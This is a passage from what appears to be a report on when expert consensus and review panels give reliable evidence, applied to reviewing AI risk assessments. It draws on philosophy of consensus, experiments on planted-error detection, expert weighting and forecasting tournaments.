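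But 95% assumes very strong biases. If various biases made each person only 70% likely to accept the claim, the chance of at least 90 out of 100 accepting it would be less than two in a million. Accidental consensus is therefore a serious possibility when nearly everyone is under strong pressure towards the same answer, even if the pressures differ, but very unlikely when the pressures are weak or mixed. An outsider can't tell which is the case by counting backgrounds.

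### Shared standards, varied evidence, varied people

Miller keeps Tucker's method of eliminating rival explanations but proposes different conditions:

1. *Social calibration*: the experts use the same standards of evidence, the same formal language and the same basic picture of what they are studying.
2. *Apparent consilience of evidence*: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
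3. *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background, funding and interests.

The first condition excludes cases where people accept the same wording but mean different things by it. Miller gives the example of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where, according to one analysis, countries could sign the same document because terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" remained open to interpretation. Reviewers who all call a risk "acceptable" may likewise have different levels of risk in mind.

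The second condition makes explicit why Tucker wanted variety among experts. Variety matters mainly because different people tend to use different methods. A toxicologist who studies animals and an epidemiologist who studies patients can each catch errors peculiar to the other's method. But people from different backgrounds sometimes rely on the same data, so Miller's condition applies to the evidence itself. Miller requires only *apparent* agreement between lines of evidence because scientists have no neutral, agreed method for weighing different kinds of evidence against each other.

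Miller holds that the third condition, varied people, doesn't reduce to the second, varied evidence. Miller's example is an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, laboratory studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies seem to share no dubious assumption. It turns out tobacco companies funded them all. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. Diversity among experts also guards against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a medical trial guards against unknown differences between patients.

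The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees. According to Miller's later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks a group should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria and use methods that limit personal interpretation. Diversity often helps with the first two, but Stegenga does not think it strictly necessary, and too much of it can make interpretation less disciplined. The smoking example supports Miller's view in cases where outsiders can't inspect how researchers produced the evidence. Where outsiders can rerun the studies, Stegenga's position is more plausible, because a sound result should hold up when repeated, even if it came from a biased laboratory.

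Stegenga's worry also shows that the first and third conditions are hard to meet together. People with different training often disagree about what a word means or how much evidence is enough, so a panel chosen for variety may lack common standards, and a panel with perfectly matched standards may consist of people who trained together. Miller reduces this difficulty by requiring little common ground. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality still use the same mathematics, so they can have a real consensus about the theory's measurable predictions. But some mathematicians reject certain kinds of proof altogether, so they can't join a consensus that depends on such proofs.

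All three conditions come in degrees, and the better an agreement meets them, the more likely it is to reflect knowledge. An agreement that fails them adds no support beyond the experts' own reasons, though the claim may still be true.

### A united front on radiation

In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a consensus report by leading geneticists. According to the historian and philosopher John Beatty, whose account Miller uses, the geneticists disagreed substantially about safe levels of radiation and hid this from readers. They worried that if they appeared divided, physicists would claim authority over radiation safety. They also believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

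Miller calls this a *non-cognitive consensus*, because the experts would probably have agreed publicly whether or not the view was true. Their professional standing and their opinion of the public were enough to make them do so, without any threats.

A broader panel might not have prevented this. Rivalry with physicists was one reason the geneticists hid their disagreement, so including physicists might have exposed it or made the geneticists more determined to hide it. Publishing each geneticist's separate estimate would have been a more direct remedy. An outside review has the same problem when its members sign a joint statement, since readers can't tell whether the members disagreed about anything important.

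### Whether anyone answers the criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino emphasises how a community handles criticism. Researchers always need background assumptions to get from data to a theory, and they seldom notice their own. Longino therefore proposes four norms, which Miller's survey sets out. The community must have public venues for criticism. Its members must respond to criticism rather than merely tolerate it, which Longino calls *uptake*. The community must have publicly recognised standards for judging theories. It must also maintain *tempered equality of intellectual authority*, under which only ability and relevant expertise decide who may take part.

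It still matters who takes part, because some criticisms may never be raised otherwise. Longino argues that a community without women or ethnic minorities has fewer sources of criticism, even if it never meant to exclude them. In one of Miller's examples, biologists who thought of the egg as passive and the sperm as active overlooked what the egg does in fertilisation. But including critics achieves little if nobody answers their criticism.

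The historian of science Naomi Oreskes turned these ideas into questions that an outsider can ask about a scientific community, which Miller reproduces in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024). Does the community have varied perspectives, and is it demographically diverse? Has it used different methods and lines of evidence? Have dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case? Is the community open to new information and able to criticise itself? The best outcome is a consensus in which even sceptical members concede, after vigorous debate, that the evidence supports the conclusion.

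Oreskes had earlier taken a different view, judging the consensus on climate change by the theory's own merits, such as successful predictions and resistance to attempts to refute it. Miller objected that the consensus itself then adds nothing to the theory's credibility, since a theory with the same merits would be just as credible if only a minority accepted it.

Critics doubt that norms of discussion are enough. Goldman points out that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal might satisfy Longino's norms on a loose reading, while biologists who ignore creationists might violate them on a strict one. Solomon and Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms, and that following them doesn't guarantee anyone will raise the criticism that matters. Intemann and de Melo-Martín ask who decides when a community has done enough to answer criticism. A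 company that profits from doubt can keep raising objections, and the uptake norm seems to require answers to all of them.

These are good reasons not to treat an open discussion as proof of a sound conclusion, but the norms still have a more modest use. A record that includes an objection, the reply and the critic's reaction to it is better evidence than a list of attendees, because a reader can check whether the reply answers the objection. The defeater cards of Gohar and colleagues could provide much of this record.

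### When a little dissent helps

A group may agree more completely than its evidence warrants because people copy the majority. In the early twentieth century, the renowned French physicist Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and several other French physicists then claimed to have observed it, though it did not exist. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, because of such conformity, a layperson should often trust a theory more when a few experts reject it than when none do.

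The argument uses a hypothesis called *Groupthink*, that once most experts had accepted a theory, virtually all the others adopted the majority view without examining the evidence. This would lead to unanimity, so unanimity makes Groupthink more probable. If Groupthink is true, the later experts' support adds nothing to that of the first majority. A few dissenters are a sign that at least some people judged for themselves.

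Unanimity also has an advantage, because more experts support the theory. To compare the two effects, Dellsén uses a Bayesian formula. Let T be the theory, G Groupthink and E the observed level of agreement, when the layperson already knows that most experts accept T. The support that E gives to T is the logarithm of

[P(E|G)P(G) + P(E|T and not G)(1 − P(G))] / [P(E|G)P(G) + P(E|not T and not G)(1 − P(G))].

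The first term is the same in the numerator and the denominator, because experts who copy the majority do so whether the theory is true or false. The larger this term is compared with the others, the closer the fraction is to one, and at one, agreement provides no support for the theory.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The chance of Groupthink is 1%. Without it, each of the other 49 experts is 90% likely to accept a true theory and 10% likely to accept a false one. The evidence for the theory is then strongest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the evidence is only about as strong as if 86 did.

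The size of the difference depends on how groupthinking experts behave. Suppose they are unanimous a quarter of the time and split exactly 95 to 5 one time in fifty. With Dellsén's other figures, unanimity is about three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, while a 95 to 5 split is over 900 times as likely. The second figure is so high because, in the example, experts who think for themselves almost never make the same mistake. Suppose instead that when a theory is false, there is a 1% chance that the evidence is misleading, in which case independent experts are each 90% likely to accept the theory. Even this small chance of a common error cuts the factor for the split from over 900 to about 90, though the split is still much stronger evidence than unanimity.

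Dellsén also proves a more general result, which assumes that independent experts would almost never agree widely on a false theory. Slight dissent is then stronger evidence for a theory than unanimity if and only if slight dissent is more likely, relative to unanimity, among independent experts judging a true theory than among groupthinking experts.

The argument has exceptions. Unanimity among experts is no reason to doubt that the Earth is round, since they are very unlikely to be wrong about it. The argument may also fail when the layperson has relevant information that the experts lack. And it doesn't apply to a very small panel. Suppose two reviewers have approved a safety case and a third, who approves 90% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones, objects. The objection is nine times as likely if the case is unsound as if it is sound. A higher chance of groupthink doesn't change this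 ratio, because a reviewer swayed by groupthink would not have objected. A board can also ask the third reviewer what is wrong, while Dellsén's layperson can't evaluate the dissenters' reasons.

Tucker is less tolerant of dissent. In 2003 Tucker counted agreement among experts as a consensus only if none of them dissented. *Historiographic Opinion* (Tucker 2009) argues that disagreement among varied, uncoerced historians is best explained by a lack of knowledge. That explanation is plausible when a field is evenly split but, as Miller points out, less plausible when only a few among hundreds dissent, since any large community is likely to contain some dissenters.

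The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a threshold between these positions. He considers a scientific claim secure when about 95% of the relevant experts accept it, in a community that is large, international and diverse. One practical advantage is that outsiders can apply this threshold without judging the science.

It is hard to decide which experts are relevant and what counts as acceptance. Oreskes classified the abstracts of papers on climate change by hand, which takes judgement. Shwed and Bearman instead wrote an algorithm to find clusters in citations, but Bruggeman and colleagues found different clusters when they separated approving citations from critical ones. If such choices can move the measured level of agreement by a few percentage points, a claim can pass or fail because of how agreement was counted.

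The percentage also doesn't show why people agree. The conditions on the community are supposed to exclude common biases, but the objection from accidental agreement applies to them as it does to Tucker's conditions. De Melo-Martín and Intemann raise the practical concern that any demand for scientific unity before action may set the bar too high and silence legitimate dissent. The threshold was also meant for whole communities. In a panel of fewer than twenty people, a single dissenter brings agreement below 95%, so for most review panels the threshold would require unanimity.

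### Whether consensus is worth aiming for

John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct their mistaken views and to justify their correct ones. On this view, a community that has stopped arguing may no longer be able to find out whether it is right. Feyerabend likewise thought that science advances through a constant stream of rival theories.

Solomon has the most developed argument of this kind. Scientists choose theories partly for empirical reasons, such as successful predictions, and partly for other reasons, such as ideology or pride. Solomon thinks each theory should attract researchers in proportion to its empirical success. If two rival theories each explain something the other doesn't, some researchers should work on each. A consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare.

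Solomon is also sceptical of meetings that try to produce consensus. The US National Institutes of Health convened panels to write consensus statements on disputed medical questions. Such a statement was premature when there was too little evidence and redundant when the evidence was clear. A panel could help only when the evidence was sufficient but not yet clear, and Solomon argues that the panels usually met too early or too late.

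Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that such panels often answer questions on the border between science and policy, which ordinary research doesn't settle, and that they can make their reasoning explicit. Whether to rely on a safety case is such a question. The board has to accept or reject the case, and can't divide its decision in proportion to the success of rival theories.

But a board can decide without a consensus among the reviewers. Beatty and Moore suggest that a community should allow dissent about the conclusion and seek agreement that the discussion was adequate. A panel could do this by stating which objections remain open and whether the objectors think they had a fair hearing. This would give the board more information than a compromise everyone can sign, and would reduce the temptation to hide disagreement, as the geneticists did in 1956.

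### From mature sciences to a single new hazard

Most of these arguments concern theories that many people have tested over a long time. Miller warns that claims at the frontier of research are often too uncertain to count as knowledge. It is also hard to judge whether a claim counts as knowledge when companies have much to gain or lose, when accepting the claim would require inconvenient action, or when it predicts a long-term trend. An assessment of a new hazard can easily have all these features.

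Even well-tested knowledge may not apply to a new case. In 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in northern England, and radiologists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the vegetation and lambs would soon fall. Their predictions failed repeatedly. Their model was based on alkaline clay soils, which trap caesium. In Cumbria's acid peat, the caesium stayed mobile and plants kept taking it up. More radiologists with the same model would have made the same prediction, but someone who understood peat might have questioned it.

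This is an argument for breadth of relevant knowledge. The panel needed someone who knew how Cumbria differed from the places where scientists had tested the model. When a hazard is new, nobody may know in advance which difference will matter. The right expert is then harder to choose, so it is more valuable to have several plausible ones.

Panel size is a greater obstacle. Tucker's argument relies on large numbers of people to make accidental agreement unlikely, and a panel of six is too small. By Tucker's standard, agreement among so few people doesn't indicate knowledge, so a board has to follow their reasoning instead. Six reviewers with known catch rates could still provide good evidence, as the models in the previous section show, but a new hazard usually has no record from which to estimate those rates.

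The method of comparing explanations does carry over. When a panel reports no serious flaw, a board can ask whether pressure, a shared funder, vague wording, deference to one member or reliance on the same data would explain that finding as well as a sound assessment would. Breadth makes some of these explanations less likely, such as deference to a former teacher, but it does little to rule out a shared funder or an error in the developer's own tests.

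## Experiments on how well groups find errors and estimate risks

The probability models in this report use an assumed catch rate for each reviewer. Experimenters have measured such rates by planting mistakes in a document and counting how many of them readers report. Other experiments have tested how well groups estimate quantities such as costs, dates and probabilities. Reviewers of an AI risk assessment need to find faults in its argument and may also need to judge its numbers.

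Very few experiments have changed only the mix of people in a group. Most changed the number of readers, their training or what they knew of each other's answers.

### How much one reader misses

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. About half replied. The median reviewer found two errors, and 16% found none. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five.

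Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

The researchers had randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-teaching package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial, but it made only a slight difference to the number of errors reviewers found. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that other attempts to improve reviewing have had mixed results.

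These trials varied training, not breadth or group size, but they give a realistic idea of how competent evaluators are. Real evaluators may be closer to the 30% at which a third evaluator was still worth having in the earlier model. If so, that would be a reason to add a new kind of reviewer without removing an existing one.

The 30% figure may understate how well reviewers would do with a single serious flaw, because a reviewer who has already found three good reasons to reject a paper has little reason to look for six more. Why reviewers missed the other six matters less if the developer fixes only the problems a review lists, because those six then stay in the document.

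### What more readers of the same kind add

Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed *N-fold inspection*, in which several small teams separately inspect the same document and someone merges their lists of faults. They tested it on a 22-page requirements document for a railway traffic control system, with 99 planted faults. Each team of three final-year computing students had six hours.

Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, repeated the experiment with nine teams. They confirmed that a single team finds few of the faults and that extra teams help. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, report the detection rates from that experiment and add rates from their own inspections of two- or three-page documents.

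| Document | Readers | Found by one team, on average | Found by all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | 9 final-year teams | 35.1% | 77.8% |
| Costume shop (average of three experiments) | 7 final-year teams | 38.9% | 83.3% |
| Missile launcher | 8 final-year teams | 36% | 76.4% |
| Missile launcher | 7 first-year teams | 20.1% | 58.8% |
| Costume shop | 8 first-year teams | 22.9% | 62.1% |

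In the railway experiment, eight extra teams more than doubled the share of faults found. But if every fault had been equally easy to find and the teams had missed faults independently, nine teams would have found 98% of them. They fell well short of that because some faults were hard for every team to find. Together, the 27 students spent up to 162 hours on 22 pages and missed 22 faults.

Kantorowitz and colleagues looked at the overlap more closely in one of the costume shop experiments, where seven teams searched for 18 faults. No fault appeared on every team's list, and fewer than half of the teams found most of the faults. Every team missed the same three faults, which, judging by their numbers in the published list, were all omissions, such as a failure to define what an invoice contains. The two faults that the most teams found were contradictions between one line and another.

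Omissions made up 11 of the 18 faults, so three faults picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five. The results from another class are more suggestive. The instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information and missing functions, and they found few faults of these kinds. Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded these results, but they are relevant to safety cases, where the worst flaw may be a threat that nobody wrote down. Reviewers who only check whether the existing text is consistent could easily miss it.

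Expertise also mattered. Eight first-year teams together found more faults than one final-year team, but considerably fewer than eight final-year teams. Kantorowitz and colleagues define a group's level of expertise as the share of faults that an unlimited number of such teams would find. They estimate it at about 80% for final-year students and 60% for first-year students. These estimates are rough because they are close to what seven to nine teams had already found, and more teams might have found more.

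More time didn't help much, at least with a short document. When Kantorowitz and colleagues gave teams 40 minutes instead of 20, the detection rates were roughly the same.

These results concern only the number and competence of the teams. Every team consisted of computing students with similar training, so nobody knows whether a railway engineer would have spotted the faults that nine student teams missed. Two findings do apply to an AI risk assessment. Several small groups working separately can find many more faults than one group, but adding more groups of the same kind stops helping before all the faults are found.

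### Giving readers different jobs

The software researchers Basili, Green and colleagues tested *perspective-based reading*, a method that deliberately makes readers approach a document differently. One person reads it as a user of the system, another as its designer and a third as its tester. Each reader also has to produce something. For example, the person reading as a user writes out how people will operate the system, and the person reading as a tester works out what to test. Basili and colleagues assumed that the combined perspectives would cover the document better.

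A related method gives each reader a particular class of fault to look for. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this with 48 graduate students in 16 teams (*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 1995). Readers assigned a class of fault found more faults of that class than readers with a checklist or no guidance did, and about as many of the other faults.

Other researchers had mixed success repeating this. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) lists eight earlier studies that compared one of these two methods with ordinary reading. Five favoured the new methods, two found no significant difference, and one had different results for its two documents. A repeat of Porter's experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies fully confirmed the original result, while repeats with students in Bari and Linköping did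 not.

A meta-analysis by Hayes suggests that the two successful studies of Porter's method may have succeeded because their participants knew the material better. They were more familiar with the notation. They were also American, and one of the documents described a cruise control system, which was more common in American cars than in European ones. If this explanation is right, telling people where to look helps mainly when they already know something about the subject. There wasn't enough data to test this explanation.

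Even the successful studies are weak evidence that variety helps. They compared readers who had a detailed procedure with readers who had a checklist or nothing, so the procedure itself may have helped, regardless of perspective. Regnell and colleagues therefore tested whether readers with different perspectives find different defects. They gave 30 master's-level students one perspective each and one of two documents, so that five students read each document from each perspective. The document describing a cash machine had 29 known defects, and the one describing a parking garage had 30.

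The three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects their readers found, how fast, or which ones. In each document, at least one student from every perspective found the same ten defects. Regnell and colleagues also simulated the experiment and concluded that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences between perspectives.

Their published counts allow a comparison of mixed and uniform teams of three, assuming each team pools its members' lists. For the parking garage, a mixed team with one reader from each perspective and a uniform team with three readers from the same perspective would both find 14.3 defects on average. For the cash machine, mixed teams would average 14.9 and uniform teams 14.4, but a uniform team of three designers would find 16.6.

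This comparison tests breadth directly because it fixes the number of readers and changes only the mix, and the mixed teams gain almost nothing. However, the students differed only in their instructions, since Regnell and colleagues had spread experience evenly across the three groups, and reading a document as a tester does not give a student a tester's knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence about panels of real specialists. It is better evidence against replacing specialists with people who imagine their perspectives, such as three machine-learning evaluators asked to imagine how an engineer, a biologist and a lawyer would read a safety case.

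Three later studies with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom also provide some support for the method. Teams with assigned perspectives found more distinct defects in program code than teams with checklists, at a lower cost per defect. Like most of the earlier studies, these compared two reading methods, so they don't separate the value of varied perspectives from the value of a good procedure.

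Several of these experiments also measured the effect of having team members meet to combine their findings. In Porter's experiment and the repeats in Bari and Strathclyde, the meetings produced no net gain. The teams found some new defects in the meetings but left out about as many that a member had found alone. A review panel can avoid this loss by attaching each member's own list to the joint report.

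### Two readers of real safety arguments

Requirements documents resemble safety cases in that a small omission can matter a great deal, but requirements documents describe what a system should do, not why it is safe. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues studied actual safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the researchers separately read three arguments and marked all the reasoning that seemed faulty.

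The first argument concerned a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them. One reader marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but they agreed on only four of the 29 different ones. The second argument concerned the safety of European airspace as a whole. The readers marked ten and eight fallacies, and again had four in common. The third argument was for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay for millions of years. One reader marked three fallacies but later withdrew one, and the other marked none.

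Across the three arguments, the readers shared eight of 45 findings. Part of this disagreement comes from record-keeping. The first argument repeated one faulty inference many times, and one reader marked every instance while the other stopped after a few. But leaving out that type of fallacy doesn't increase their agreement, because it removes all four findings they shared in the first argument and leaves 13 fallacies that only one of them had marked.

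These readers had no answer key, so the low overlap between their findings doesn't establish that a second reviewer of a safety case nearly doubles the number of flaws found. Low overlap is also often a sign that many flaws remain undiscovered, and statisticians can estimate how many, but the lack of an answer key limits that inference too. In the first argument, for example, each reader marked two passages as ambiguous, and they chose different passages. They may have noticed different flaws, or they may have had different ideas about what counts as one. Greenwell and colleagues settled the final list by discussion, which can't show whether an independent expert would have accepted it.

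The study increased the number of readers from one to two but did not compare broader and narrower groups. Both readers knew some logic, and the researchers chose arguments that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The reader with more experience in logic found more kinds of fallacies.

Both readers also noticed a substantive gap in the second argument, which relied on the safety of each region but did not cover handovers of aircraft between air traffic controllers. So people from outside a field can find some gaps in its safety arguments by following the reasoning carefully. Greenwell and colleagues did not try to judge the safety of the systems themselves, so their study does not show whether outsiders can tell which gaps are dangerous.

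A proper experiment would plant known flaws in a safety case and compare how well mixed and uniform panels find them. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, point out that people review such arguments by hand, which takes expensive expertise. The expense may be one reason such experiments are scarce.

### Weighting experts by their record

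An AI risk assessment may also depend on a number that nobody can measure directly, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The simplest way to combine several experts' estimates is to average them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a set of questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
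2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high value.
3. The analyst checks where the true answers fell. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one below the low value, nine on each side of the middle value and one above the high value.
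4. The analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are, since an expert who gives enormous ranges is rarely wrong but not very informative.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter. Even a famous expert will have almost no influence if their ranges miss ten of the 20 true answers, when they should miss only two.

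Weights fitted to one set of questions may not work well on others. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested for this using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. For each study, they repeatedly calculated weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times. The advantage came from narrower ranges, as the performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-back questions than the equally weighted ones.

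Colson and Cooke changed how much weight each expert received but did not vary the diversity of the panel. Their result still makes it less risky to invite unusual experts, because the method can give no weight to those who turn out to be inaccurate. But the method may also reduce the real breadth of a panel, since two or three experts out of a dozen can receive most of the weight.

A panel without such test questions might rely on reputation. Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to the actual scores. Burgman and colleagues therefore recommend broadly defined expert groups, with structured questions and feedback. Their finding supports testing experts and not excluding people merely for lacking status. It doesn't show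 that a broader group would have been more accurate than a narrower one of the same size.

The main obstacle to using Cooke's method for AI is finding suitable test questions. An analyst can ask experts how a model will score on next month's hacking tasks and soon check their answers. But an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to draw questions from, and someone who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into what attackers will do with the model.

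### Seeing other people's estimates

In an information cascade, people ignore what they know and copy those who spoke first. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) studied a milder effect in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, and could revise their answers over several rounds. Some saw only their own earlier answers, while others saw the group's average or everyone's individual answers.

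The students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, so the narrow range was not a sign of accuracy.

For example, suppose five reviewers estimate the chance of an accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, and the true chance is 8%, which is within their range. After seeing each other's figures, they revise to 3%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 5%. Their average barely changes, from 4% to 3.8%, but their range no longer includes 8%, so a board that looks only at the final figures would think a risk that high very unlikely.

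Farrell replied to Lorenz and colleagues that most individuals in the experiment became more accurate, even though the group did not. This is a benefit if each person will act on their own estimate, but it matters less to a board that will combine the estimates.

In experiments by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), the group's average estimate also improved when people saw the answers of a few others in a network where everyone had the same number of connections. The people with the worst initial estimates revised them the most, which pulled the average towards the truth. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

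These experiments varied how participants communicated but not the breadth of the group. They still matter for a broad panel because discussion can remove the differences its members were chosen for. Members can also learn from discussion, as when an attack specialist tells the evaluators what criminals already do. If the panel publishes its estimates from before and after discussion, a board can see how much they changed.

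### The persuasion tournament

The largest test of varied forecasters on catastrophic risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute recruited experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as *superforecasters*, people who had predicted short-range events unusually well. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages over four months. They were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

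The two groups' median estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of about eight. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Months of debate, with money at stake, did little to close such gaps. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, reports that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill did not lead them to shared estimates, despite hopes that they would.

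The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a longer and more focused exchange. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is useful for a divided panel because the answers may partly settle a disagreement that nobody can settle now.

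By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

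Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions concerned three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. The Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, surprised people most. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

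On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

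Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected any of these errors, because both groups erred in the same direction despite their very different backgrounds. An equal average of their probabilities for the four AI outcomes is 17.2%, worse than the experts' figure alone, and an equal average of their hydrogen forecasts is $4.00, worse than the superforecasters' figure alone. These examples are some of the tournament's biggest surprises, so they exaggerate how often the two groups err in the same direction, but surprises are also when a risk assessment most needs correcting.

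The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. However, that median combined many forecasts and also mixed experts with superforecasters, so the gain doesn't show how much adding the second group helped. A test of that would compare the median of, for example, 40 experts with the median of 20 experts and 20 superforecasters.

Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the combined forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one happens, so its score is no reason to trust it on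 extreme risks. But extending a trend takes almost no effort, and a panel that judges how soon a model will reach a dangerous capability should at least explain why its estimate differs from the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts with their estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An analyst could therefore use Cooke's method on the first 38 answers to weight the participants, but would have little reason to think that the weights favoured the right estimate of extinction risk. Some of the tournament's other questions will have answers in 2030, which may provide a better test.

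Until then, a board that receives estimates of 3% and 0.38% can't choose between them by looking at who has forecast well so far. Averaging them to get 1.7% would hide the disagreement. A more useful report would give both estimates, the main reasons for each and what would change each group's mind. The board could then check whether its decision would be the same under either estimate.

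## Studies of involving affected people and the public

Educated members of the public did far worse at forecasting than experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament. But people who live with a hazard, or use a risky product every day, may know facts that no expert on a review panel knows. Involving them may also make a decision fairer, or merely more popular. Most research on this concerns environmental decisions, such as how to clean up a polluted site. Much of it measures these benefits together, so it is hard to tell whether the participants made an assessment more accurate or only more legitimate.

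### What non-experts know

The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, has published two long reports on the subject. One of them, *Understanding Risk* (1996), describes affected citizens as having essential information even though they may lack technical expertise. It gives the example of estimating how much pesticide farm-workers absorb, where an analyst has to assume how the workers apply it but the workers know how they actually do.

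A safety case for an AI system can depend on similar assumptions. Suppose a developer argues that a system that suggests drug doses is safe because a nurse checks every dose. A machine-learning evaluator has no particular reason to doubt this, but a nurse who works night shifts may know that nobody has time to check.

Affected people can also point out harms that the analysts left out. Studies of a proposed radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, were incomplete because they covered effects on health but not on the local economy. Many Nevadans also thought it unfair that their state, which had no nuclear power plants, should take the country's waste. That complaint could be justified even if every estimate in the studies was correct.

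At Hanford, a nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a broad working group asked for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm the land. This example is more directly relevant to accuracy, because the danger from contaminated soil depends on how people use the land.

### Dilution, capture and delay

Critics of public participation say it slows decisions and can make them worse by including people unfamiliar with the science, as the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) acknowledges. These critics included the US Environmental Protection Agency's own scientific advisers, who, according to Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2000), wrote to the head of the agency in 1999 to ask whether stakeholder processes were moving it away from good science.

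The flaw-finding model gives some idea of when this worry is justified. In this example, a tenth of serious flaws are false assumptions about how people use the system, and nobody on the panel of two evaluators and a good engineer can see them. With the same figures as before, a clean review leaves an 8.2% chance of a serious flaw. Adding a nurse who catches half of the false assumptions, and nothing else, lowers this to 6.3%. But replacing one of the evaluators with the nurse raises it from 8.2% to 9.0%. The nurse catches 5% of all serious flaws, while the replaced evaluator would have caught 7.2% that the other evaluator overlooks.

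The nurse could contribute this without a seat on the panel, though. The panel could keep both evaluators and interview several nurses about the dose check. The interviews would take some of the reviewers' time, but the panel would lose much less expertise than by giving up an evaluator.

Organised interests can also dominate a process that looks open. *Deliberation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report, describes a negotiation over the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The one significant interested party that refused to take part persuaded the US Senate to override the result in its favour. Poor or unorganised groups, by contrast, may attend every meeting but lack the money, time or scientific help to make their case. The report's committee recommended paying for technical help from sources these groups trust.

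Anyone who gains from delay can ask for more analysis or discussion, and the committee notes that even regulators are tempted to do so. A competitor of the developer would have this motive in a review of an AI system.

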